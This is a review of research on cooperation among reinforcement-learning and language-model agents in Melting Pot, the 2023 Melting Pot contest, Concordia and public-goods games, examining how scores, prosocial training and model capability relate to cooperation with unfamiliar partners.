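V-MPO had the highest average, followed by OPRE and then A3C. Most of V-MPO's lead came from competitive games such as King of the Hill, where two teams fight for control of an area. Against one unfamiliar team, V-MPO agents averaged 628 points each, while A3C and OPRE agents lost about 900. All three algorithms performed similarly in games with mixed motives.

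In one exception, V-MPO agents scored about twice as much as the others in a version of Commons Harvest where one player can defend a room of apples. But each algorithm was trained only once per game, so it is hard to know how much of any single difference is due to luck.

### Why prosocial agents did worse overall

Prosocial agents scored lower on average than self-interested ones. Leibo and colleagues' main explanation is that the prosocial agents trained only with partners who cooperated, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

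The suite's matrix-style games make this easy to examine. Eight players walk around collecting tokens that stand for the moves of a textbook game. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive payoffs according to the tokens they hold. A player with three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token counts as cooperating with probability 75%. The Prisoner's Dilemma version uses the textbook payoffs given earlier, and the Stag Hunt version pays 4 each for two stag players, 2 for playing hare, and nothing for playing stag against hare. OPRE agents had these focal per-capita returns:

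| Game and partners | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six focal agents with two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one focal agent with seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, one focal agent with seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag Hunt, one focal agent with seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 |

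Prosocial agents did better than self-interested ones with their training partners. With two defectors, their return in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 22.8 to 6.6, which fits the explanation. But self-interested agents got only 7.3 with two defectors, so the prosocial agents lost their advantage but were not far behind.

Prosocial agents earned a fifth as much as self-interested ones among unconditional cooperators, who weren't exploiting anyone. Cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 and defecting earns 4, so prosocial agents would have earned about three quarters as much if both types had equal numbers of encounters. They therefore probably had far fewer. Prosocial training may be the reason, since it rewards an agent just as much for encounters between other players and so gives it less reason to seek out its own.

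In the Stag Hunt, the prosocial agents earned little more than the random agent's 1.3, apparently because they lacked a policy for partners who don't cooperate and kept trying to hunt stag with them. Exploitation doesn't quite describe this result either, because a hare player gets 2 whatever its partner does and so gains nothing at a stag player's expense.

Sharing rewards can also make learning harder. Leibo and colleagues mention "lazy agents", which receive the group's reward whether or not they contribute, and so may never learn to contribute. In one chemistry game, where players carry molecules around to keep reactions going, self-interested OPRE agents earned 238 each with their training partners, while prosocial ones earned 5. Exploitation by strangers can't explain the prosocial agents' low score, because they were playing only with partners they had trained with.

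### Where prosocial training helped

In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random play. Self-interested agents of all three kinds earned nothing with their training partners, because nobody had a reason to clean:

| Agents and partners in Clean Up | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, training partners | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prosocial, training partners | 36.9 | 72.8 | 188.6 |
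| Self-interested, with three free-riders | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prosocial, with three free-riders | 3.5 | 18.7 | 28.4 |
| Prosocial, copies of one agent | 20.9 | 16.7 | 13.5 |

The choice of algorithm made no difference while agents were self-interested, but once they shared rewards, V-MPO earned five times as much as A3C. This agrees with the SocialJax results, which suggested that better learning helps most when agents already have a common interest.

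However, much of V-MPO's advantage depended on having the right team. Its score fell by 93% when copies of one agent filled every place, a sign that the group relied on particular members to clean. V-MPO also did best with the three free-riders, which gave it the top rescaled score of 1 in that scenario, but its raw score of 28.4 was only 15% of what the group earned on its own.

Self-interested agents earned points when they joined a population of cleaners, but A3C agents averaged only 92. Exploiters, which had trained alongside those same cleaners, averaged 723. The ordinary agents had trained in an orchard with hardly any apples, so they may have had too little practice even at free-riding.

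The open version of Commons Harvest has a similar pattern. The strangers there fire their beams often and harvest without restraint.

| Players on the open map | Self-interested V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen focal agents | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Fourteen focal agents, two strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Ten focal agents, six strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |

When playing among themselves, self-interested agents collected about half as many apples as random players, as Perolat and colleagues had found with skilled harvesters. Prosocial agents collected four times as many as self-interested ones. Playing with two strangers removed most of that advantage, and playing with six turned it into a disadvantage. Here the prosocial agents were open to exploitation, since anyone could take the apples they left on the trees.

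The results changed again when a single player could guard a room. Self-interested V-MPO agents each earned a reward worth 99 apples with their training partners and 91 with six strangers, while prosocial V-MPO agents earned 26 and 16. This matches Perolat and colleagues' earlier finding that self-interest leads an agent to harvest sustainably when it can keep others out.

### Why training on the test sometimes failed

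An exploiter trains against the same players it meets in the test and, as one might expect, it often did best. With unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiter earned 55.7, about twice as much as self-interested OPRE.

In Clean Up with three free-riders, however, the four exploiters earned nothing, because each maximised its own reward and none cleaned. On the open harvest map with two strangers, they earned 16.1 each, no more than ordinary self-interested agents and less than the 24.5 earned by prosocial V-MPO agents. Practice with the test players had not changed the conflict among the exploiters. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group would give a better upper limit.

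Exploiters failed in King of the Hill for a different reason. The background team was so strong that a beginner lost almost every point and had little chance to discover what worked. Agents that trained against each other had an easier start, because their opponents were beginners too and improved at about the same rate. Against one team, the exploiters lost 990 points each, while V-MPO agents lost 3. That team had trained with V-MPO on the game's normal rewards, so its play may have been unusually familiar to the V-MPO agents.

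### How the background players fared

Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' average return in scenarios that weren't purely competitive and where focal agents weren't the majority. On average, background players earned more with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly, so their prosocial training did little to help their partners.

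The rise in returns usually didn't come with more inequality among the background players. In Chicken, however, their earnings rose a lot but became slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to take advantage of.

These figures affect how to interpret the main result. Prosocial agents scored worse partly because the focal score leaves out the returns of the programs they helped. That score may be what matters to a company choosing which agents to sell, but the background players' return is probably a better guide for everyone else who encounters those agents.

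### What changed in Melting Pot 2.0

The second version has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. It also lets players have different roles, with different observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times per game instead of once.

The ranking of the algorithms changed between 2021 and 2022. A3C, the simplest of the three, came last in 2021 but first on average in 2022, when it was called ACB. V-MPO came second and OPRE third. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to PopArt, a component that puts rewards of very different sizes on a common scale, so that the same settings work for games worth one point and games worth hundreds. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in 2022.

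No experiment tested PopArt separately, and the scenarios, the hardware and some training settings had also changed. But V-MPO's earlier lead may have come more from PopArt than from a better way of learning. A ranking that can change this easily is weak evidence about which algorithms make good partners.

Results by type of game were as follows:

| Games | Result with unfamiliar players |
|---|---|
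| Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors, Capture the Flag | Close to random play |
| Clean Up | Only prosocial agents clearly better than random |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest | Prosocial agents best |
| Coins | No agents learned to cooperate |
| Most others | Better than random, with much room for improvement |

Self-interested agents again did better overall. Prosocial agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, whereas in 2021 they did badly with strangers in both games. The new suite added two-player versions of these games and many new scenarios, so the change may be due to the tests as much as the agents. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that agents would need to balance self-interest and prosociality depending on the situation. Neither kind of training produced agents that could do this reliably.

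In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored every trained agent. The background players were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. In Coins, by contrast, random play did so badly that the rescaled scores made all the trained agents look successful, although none of them had learned to cooperate.

### Later algorithms

One possible remedy is to train with more varied partners. Agents that learn together improve at the same pace, so they rarely meet anyone much better or worse than themselves. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) saved copies of their agents throughout training and sorted them by score. At the start of some episodes, they replaced the current agents with saved ones drawn at random from different levels, so some training games included both skilled players and near-beginners.

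They added this method to MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and tested it in one scenario from each of six games. It raised scores by about 402% on average. Sorting the copies raised the score from 0.22 to 0.76 in a game where players only have to agree on a colour, but only from 9.8 to 10.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method also depends on how finely the researchers divide the levels. With the coarsest division they tried, the Prisoner's Dilemma score dropped to 4.2.

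A percentage gain can be large because the starting score was tiny. In the Stag Hunt scenario with seven stag players, the new method reached about 14 after 200 million frames of training. Plain A3C agents had earned 34 in the same scenario in 2021, after a billion steps. If the two studies measured returns in the same way, longer training helped more in this scenario than the better method did.

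Another approach is to respond to what a partner does during the game. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) uses a language model to guess other players' strategies and reports large gains in some contests. Against an opponent that always played scissors, its agent averaged 63.8, while PPO and OPRE both scored slightly below zero. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, however, it averaged 40.6 and OPRE 67.2. An agent that recognises a fixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors can play the winning move, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it must also consider how its partner will react.

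Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, address the weakness of prosocial agents more directly. Their method makes an agent more likely to choose mutually beneficial actions when its dealings with the other player have gone well, so cooperation depends on the partner's behaviour. They report strong cooperation and resistance to exploitation across several social dilemmas.

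Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, store teammates' and opponents' past behaviour. A second network uses this record to set the parameters of the agent's policy, so the policy changes depending on who the agent is playing with. They report better results than established methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents in Melting Pot and two other sets of games. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that its method scored highest among those it compared in a two-player version of Coop Mining. The paper treats this game as having a cooperative objective, so the result is more about coordination than about resisting temptation.

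Agents can do well in Melting Pot games without playing with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained communicating agents in four of the games but deliberately left out the test scenarios, which pair agents with unfamiliar partners. It also gave all players a single shared reward, which removed any conflict of interest. The agents clearly outperformed ordinary independent learners after 500,000 steps, but this shows only that they learned faster to work with familiar partners.

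A high relative score also doesn't necessarily mean that agents cooperate well. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), the better version of a new method scores 100% in Clean Up and MAPPO scores 86%. The scale appears to run from the worst method in the comparison to the best, since one method scores exactly zero in all three games shown. On such a scale, a method could score 100% and still leave the river polluted, because the score means only that no other method did better.

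These papers use different games, amounts of training and scoring scales, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. But they suggest that agents can cooperate better with unfamiliar partners if they train with varied partners or adapt to their current one. An agent with a higher training score doesn't necessarily have either advantage.

### Algorithms compared at one network size

The baseline experiments compare learning algorithms and objectives at roughly one network capacity, so they don't show whether larger networks cooperate better. In 2021, all three kinds of agent had the same core network, with two image-processing layers, two layers of 64 units and a memory of 128 units. V-MPO had an extra layer for rescaling rewards, and OPRE had extra parts for choosing among its simpler policies. The second version of the suite kept the same layer sizes.

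Melting Pot would nevertheless work well for testing the effect of capacity, because its background players stay the same whichever agent is being tested. In the 2017 comparison, the rivals' networks apparently changed size too. In a Melting Pot scenario with a single focal agent, researchers could vary the size of that agent's network while keeping its partners fixed.

Clean Up would be a good test of whether agents fail from lack of skill or lack of motive. If self-interested agents fail there because they have no reason to clean, their scores should stay near zero even with larger networks. Prosocial agents have a reason to clean, so they could gain more from extra capacity, as long as they didn't use it to settle into narrower roles.

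## What did the winning entries in the 2023 Melting Pot contest do well?

In 2023, researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind used Melting Pot to run a public contest in cooperating with unfamiliar agents. The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand instead of training the agents. Its agents were good at recognising teammates, dividing work among themselves and, in one game, hunting down everyone else. Eight teams beat the best earlier algorithms, but the highest-scoring teams often left the background players badly off.

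The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The organisers had hoped and expected that agents would need to cooperate to earn a high return. The contest report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), describes a weaker condition. The organisers chose scenarios where an agent *can* reach its goals while promoting social welfare, which leaves open whether it could also reach them by other means.

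### Four games and one score

Each team submitted agents for four games. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, describe the rules from the point of view of a team that took part:

- Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix is the token-collecting game for eight players. Defecting against a cooperator pays 5 here instead of 4.
- Clean Up, with seven players, is the river-cleaning game.
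- Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players, who plant berries of three colours. A colour ripens faster the more common it is, so everyone gains from agreeing on one, but the players prefer different colours.
- Territory: Rooms has nine players, who claim walls that then pay out at random. A beam can destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode.

According to AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, each scenario is scored on a scale where 0 is the result of the worst algorithm in the Melting Pot 2.0 experiments and 1 is the result of the best. A team's scenario scores are averaged within each game, and its overall score is the average of the four game scores. Reaching 1 overall can be harder than matching any one of those algorithms, because the best one may differ between scenarios.

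Scores can go well above 1, so an entry can win by specializing in a few games. For example, an entry that scores 2.5 in two games and 0 in two others averages 1.25, which beats an entry that scores 1.1 in all four. Something like this happened in the contest, where the top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues now think that ranking teams by their scores in each game would have prevented this.

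### From 600 participants to 23 teams

The report counts more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, but far fewer reached the final test:

| Stage | Teams that took part | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 73 | 22 public | 4 | 8 |
| Practice | 23 | 12 held out | 20 | 8 |
| Final | 23 | 51 held out | 80 | 8 |

The figure of 600 probably includes everyone who signed up, since only 73 teams submitted any agents. The final results come from 23 teams, each of which could choose up to three of its earlier entries and keep the best score.

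The 51 final scenarios included the 12 practice scenarios, almost a quarter of the total. For ten days, teams could see their scores on those 12 and adjust their agents, though they had no access to the background players' code. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended.

The ranking seems fairly stable. It stayed the same when the organisers dropped the top and bottom quarters of the results and averaged the rest, although the teams' scores were then much closer together. Some of the leaders' margin therefore came from extreme episodes.

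### Rules, rewards and mixtures of the two

The contest report describes how five of the leading teams built their agents. Their approaches to the Prisoner's Dilemma show how much they differed:

| Team | Method | Prisoner's Dilemma policy |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (winner) | Hand-written rules | Collect defection tokens whenever any are in view |
| rookie (second) | Reinforcement learning combined with hand-written strategies | Each agent is a cooperator or a defector from the start |
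| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning with custom rewards | Large training bonus for cooperative encounters |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperate, but switch after repeated defections |
| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning with custom rewards | Training reward for mutual cooperation only |

The winner's agents thus defected by default in the one game that is explicitly a Prisoner's Dilemma, and of the eight entries that the report analyses in detail, the winner's was the weakest in this game. MeltingTeam found in its own tests that always cooperating generally earned its agents more than always defecting. One likely reason is that in many scenarios most of the players come from the same team, so a team of defectors would mostly be defecting against itself.

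MeltingTeam thought the ideal policy would be to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. But its agents couldn't easily tell the two groups apart using the images, so the team trained them to cooperate with everybody. As in the 2017 Gathering experiments, the more hostile policy was harder to carry out, and agents without the necessary skill were more peaceful.

Marlshmallows wrote its agents' rules by hand, so the agents did not have to learn them. It could watch the agents play, find a weakness and correct that part of the program. Trivedi and colleagues note that this approach worked because the rules of the four games are easy for people to understand, and that trained agents might have done better in more complicated games.

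The teams that used reinforcement learning put much of their effort into changing the rewards. In Clean Up, whenever anyone ate an apple, Tess-v1 rewarded the agents that had cleaned during the last ten steps. This gave cleaners quick feedback about a benefit that would otherwise have gone to others. MeltingTeam rewarded its agents directly for removing pollution, though less than for eating an apple, and trained them on the group's average reward.

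In Territory, MeltingTeam first trained one agent while all the others stood still, so that it could learn to break through walls and explore. The team then added active opponents a few at a time. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents that trained together soon all planted red berries and forgot the value of attacking anyone who planted another colour, so Tess-v1 added players that moved at random to keep providing targets.

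### Recognising teammates

Melting Pot draws focal players at random, so a team can't assign roles to particular agents in advance. During the game, the agents can communicate only through their actions. Several teams worked around these limits with a kind of secret handshake.

At the start of Clean Up, the winner's agents walk to the western wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest become harvesters. One cleaner goes to eat apples if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other does so if it has seen three. Both also leave when they have seen no dirt for 20 steps, and return to cleaning when the apples run out. The monkey_king agents line up in a similar way and adjust the number of cleaners based on how many teammates appear.

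In Territory, the winner's agents begin by turning and firing their claiming beams in a set pattern, so they can identify any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a stranger. Agents from the rookie team, Qin and colleagues, identify each other by the walls they paint first. In Allelopathic Harvest, the rookie team wanted its agents to turn blue to show they were on the same team, but it had mixed up the codes for red and blue. The team found the mistake only on the last day and scored poorly in that game, though it did well in Clean Up and Territory.

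The agents show real cooperative skill in recognising each other, agreeing on roles without a leader and adapting when someone is missing. But in Territory, the winner's agents also use the signal that identifies teammates to pick out strangers to attack. They stay out of a stranger's firing range until it has fired and briefly can't fire again, and then move in. The report illustrates one episode in which two focal agents eliminate the only background player and then share the territory peacefully.

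### How the background players fared

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal agents' returns with those of the background players. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns, and the gap was especially large for hand-written agents. The organisers hadn't expected anyone to exploit the difference between the two groups, because they had been thinking of reinforcement learning agents.

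The winner's program suggests how the gap could arise in each game:

| Game | What the winner's agents do | Likely effect on background players |
|---|---|---|
| Territory: Rooms | Eliminate strangers and claim their walls | They lose all further reward |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect by default | Cooperators get nothing from an encounter with a committed defector |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Turn other berries red and attack green players | Red berries ripen faster for everyone, but green players are attacked |
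| Clean Up | Clean, but leave when enough others are cleaning | They may do more of the work, but can still eat the apples |

The harm is clearest in Territory, where removed players can't return. It is more ambiguous in Clean Up. In one scenario, the background players clean if they see a focal agent cleaning. Some focal agents learned to start cleaning and then leave to eat while the background players continued. Trivedi and colleagues don't consider this necessarily antisocial.

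This harm did not lower a team's score, because the score leaves out what the background players earn. The organisers recommend that future contests also measure the background players' return and use more than one measure of social welfare. They planned their next contest for language-model agents.

### Estimating abilities from scores

A high score could come from cooperating well or from doing well where cooperation isn't needed. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 26 entries from 12 teams to try to separate the two.

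The researchers started with the organisers' 16 labels for the test scenarios. Each label names a demand, such as reciprocity or following a convention, that is either present or absent in a scenario. Three labels were redundant, because time pressure, partner choice and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning also matched each other. Of the remaining 13, the researchers kept the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

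For each entry, the model estimates an ability for each of the seven demands and one number called the base chance, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score in a scenario is a product of seven factors:

predicted score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

Each demand's factor λ is the entry's ability for that demand if the demand is present, and the base chance if it is absent. Because the factors are multiplied, a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one.

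The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values and narrows them to those that fit the observed scores. At the start, every level of ability is equally likely, and the base chance is expected to be high, about 0.83 on average. The scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as an entry's probability of success when no demands are present. Under their formula, however, the predicted score in that case is the base chance multiplied by itself seven times, so small differences in base chance have a large effect on the predicted score.

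Take two invented entries. Entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for every demand. Entry B has a base chance of 0.80 and abilities of 0.9. With two demands present, A's predicted score is 0.95⁵ × 0.6², or about 0.28. The other cases work the same way:

| Demands present | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

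Entry A is worse than Entry B at meeting each demand, but it wins in scenarios with two or fewer demands, and Entry B wins only when there are at least three. If most scenarios in a contest have few demands, the less cooperative entry will win.

### What the estimates show

The real entries partly follow the same pattern: higher-scoring entries had higher base chances. The winner's three entries had base chances of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with about 0.74 for the three entries from Team 11, which placed near the bottom. With no demands present, the formula predicts scores of 0.26 to 0.29 for the winner's entries and about 0.12 for Team 11's.

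Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities than the winner in reciprocity and convention-following. The winner's reciprocity estimates were 0.41 to 0.42, while two of Team 4's entries had estimates of 0.82 and 0.83. The entries didn't differ clearly in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure.

The winner's one outstanding ability was coping when background players outnumbered its agents, and its estimate for this "visitor" demand was almost 1. Tešić and colleagues count this ability as prosocial, but visitors can also succeed by free-riding, as they can in Clean Up when the background players are devoted cleaners.

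Several entries that used reinforcement learning also had high base chances, so Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that leading teams of both kinds gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

### Does a high base chance mean less cooperation?

The winner's code and the background players' returns are direct evidence that some top entries exploited unfamiliar players. There is less certainty about the broader claim that the model is meant to support, which concerns where the leading entries earned their points.

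One problem is that the researchers dropped six demands because scores weren't lower when they were present. They made this selection using the higher-scoring entries, so they were likely to drop a demand that those entries met well. Defence and flexibility aren't among the final seven labels, although the contest report's earlier analysis included both and the winner did very well on them.

The model therefore treats a scenario as having no demands if it requires flexibility but none of the seven remaining demands. If an entry does well there because it is flexible, the model raises the entry's base chance. That base chance may then reflect some of the cooperative skills it is supposed to exclude, such as the ability of the winner's agents to share roles.

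The estimated abilities are also easy to misread because they depend on the base chance. Suppose one entry scores 0.12 in every scenario, regardless of its demands. The model can fit these scores with a base chance of 0.74 and abilities of 0.74. Suppose another entry scores 0.32 when there are no demands and 0.20 when reciprocity is required. Its estimated base chance is about 0.85 and its estimated reciprocity is about 0.53. The first entry has the higher estimated reciprocity even though it scores lower when reciprocity is required.

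Putting the published estimates into the formula shows that this matters for real entries:

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 (winner) | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.288 | 0.143 |
| Team 4, entry 17 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Team 11, entry 25 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Team 4's entry has a higher predicted score than the winner's when reciprocity is the only demand, but Team 11's does not, even though its estimated reciprocity is much higher than the winner's. Comparing predicted scores would be a safer guide to cooperation than comparing abilities.

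Some labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the estimates for them are imprecise. For the winner's best-scoring entry, the plausible range for teaching is 0.61 to 0.93. With ranges that wide, the entries may have differed in how well they taught even though their scores show no clear difference.

The model also leaves out which game a scenario belongs to. Among the public scenarios, background players that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the final scenarios followed the same pattern, an entry that was just bad at one of these games would seem to lack reciprocity. Similarly, the rookie team's mix-up of red and blue could look like a failure to follow conventions in Allelopathic Harvest. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the games may have affected the estimates, but they had too little data to include the games in the model.

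Finally, the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. The researchers compared ability profiles only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores, which could still leave almost three quarters unexplained. The test was also fairly easy. For most entries, each scenario supplied 16 data points, each an average over five episodes, and the researchers fitted the model to 653 of the 816 points and tested it on the rest. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have supplied points for both, and a random split would do this for nearly all of them. To test whether the estimated abilities carry over to new situations, researchers would have to leave whole scenarios out of the fitting and predict the scores on those.

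## Do more capable language-model agents cooperate more?

Unlike the agents in the 2017 experiments, a language-model agent has usually been trained before it starts playing. It runs on a large neural network that learned from vast amounts of text. Researchers describe the game's rules in a written prompt and ask the agent for a move. The network normally stays fixed during play, so the agent can adjust to its partner only through the record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

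When a language-model agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma by naming an option, cooperating takes no more skill than defecting. The 2017 explanation, that larger networks are better at whichever strategy is harder to carry out, should therefore apply less. It may still apply where an agent has to work out how much it can safely take from a shared stock, or persuade others to agree to a joint plan.

The effect of capability on cooperation varies by game and depends on whether "capable" means larger, newer or better at reasoning. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as any of these, and the same model can look very cooperative in one study and very uncooperative in another.

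### The Concordia contest

In 2024, after the Melting Pot contest, where the winner's agents hunted down strangers, several of the same researchers helped run a contest for language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Concordia is a simulator that works in ordinary language. Agents write what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens and tells each agent what it observes.

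The contest had five settings:

| Setting | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Play Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with time to talk before each choice |
| Pub | Choose a pub with friends who have different favourites, when some pubs may be closed |
| Haggling | Agree on prices with other merchants |
| Labour action | Strike for higher wages, or work and earn today's pay |
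| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages and contribute to their defence |

As in Melting Pot, the agents met unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. The Concordia protocol scores an agent by the share of players in the scenario who end up cooperating with each other, rather than by the tested agents' rewards alone. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners to test whether agents could also cope when little cooperation was available.

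Twenty-five teams entered agents. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest, though the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five entries did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The organisers ranked entries mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and the top three were the same under several other ranking methods.

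Entries did worse in scenarios that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each label lowered the expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

But these labels overlap heavily with the settings. Only the pub setting has the coordination label, only the reality show has the convention label, and the persuasion label applies to every setting except haggling. Low scores for "coordination" could mean that the pub scenarios were hard for some other reason.

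The contest can't show whether stronger models cooperate better, because every entry used the same small model from 2024, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the scaffold, the code that builds the model's prompts and handles memory and calculations. Using the same small model made the contest fair and affordable, but the model sometimes produced meaningless output, so the average of 0.43 is weak evidence of how larger or later models would perform. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests they had tailored their scaffolds to the practice set.

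### Reasoning models and the common pot

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared conventional language models with reasoning models in the same game. Reasoning models' training encourages them to work through a problem at length before answering.

Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups, then decides how many to put into its group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the group's members share it equally. With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the group's total but returns only about 0.23 to the contributor, so each agent earns more by keeping its tokens.

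One of the groups is a sanctioning institution, where members can spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, while each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. The prompt includes these rules but doesn't give the agents a goal.

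The researchers ran the models between January and March 2025:

| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
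| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, but so did GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the developer alone doesn't explain the gap. Contributions by o1-mini agents declined to zero over the game, and their explanations were often plain free-riding arguments, such as that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while all the language models did the reverse.

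Within o3-mini, though, contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort. Payoffs fell, and at high effort the agents earned less than they would have if none of them had contributed. Punishment accounts for the loss, because each punishment removes a total of four tokens from the group. GPT-4o agents almost never punished and earned the most, although they contributed less than any other conventional model. The high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run, so they are much less certain than the others.

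An earlier study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), found that stronger models cooperated better. It introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource and repeatedly decide how much to harvest. Of the models available at the time, only the largest and most powerful ever sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was important to success.

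Smaller models may have failed in GovSim because they couldn't foresee the effect of everyone's harvest. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that addresses this by telling each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink. In the public goods game, an agent can contribute without such a forecast, and one that calculates carefully will see that it gains by free-riding. On this reading, the two studies together fit the 2017 explanation. But they used different models, and the agents could talk to each other only in GovSim, so this reading is plausible but not established.

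Capable models can also fail to cooperate when they have nothing to gain by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise the group's revenue, in a game where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers then automated one side of the communication to test whether agents were failing to share information or failing to use it, and found that several capable models withheld information. This game isn't a social dilemma, so neither greed nor fear explains the failure.

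### Twenty-five models in the same games

In a broader comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt stated how many rounds there would be, usually ten.

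The models were similar in games of coordination, competition and strategic depth, such as auctions and guessing what others will guess. Their coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. Rates for the three developers with the most models show how differently their products changed:

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
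|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
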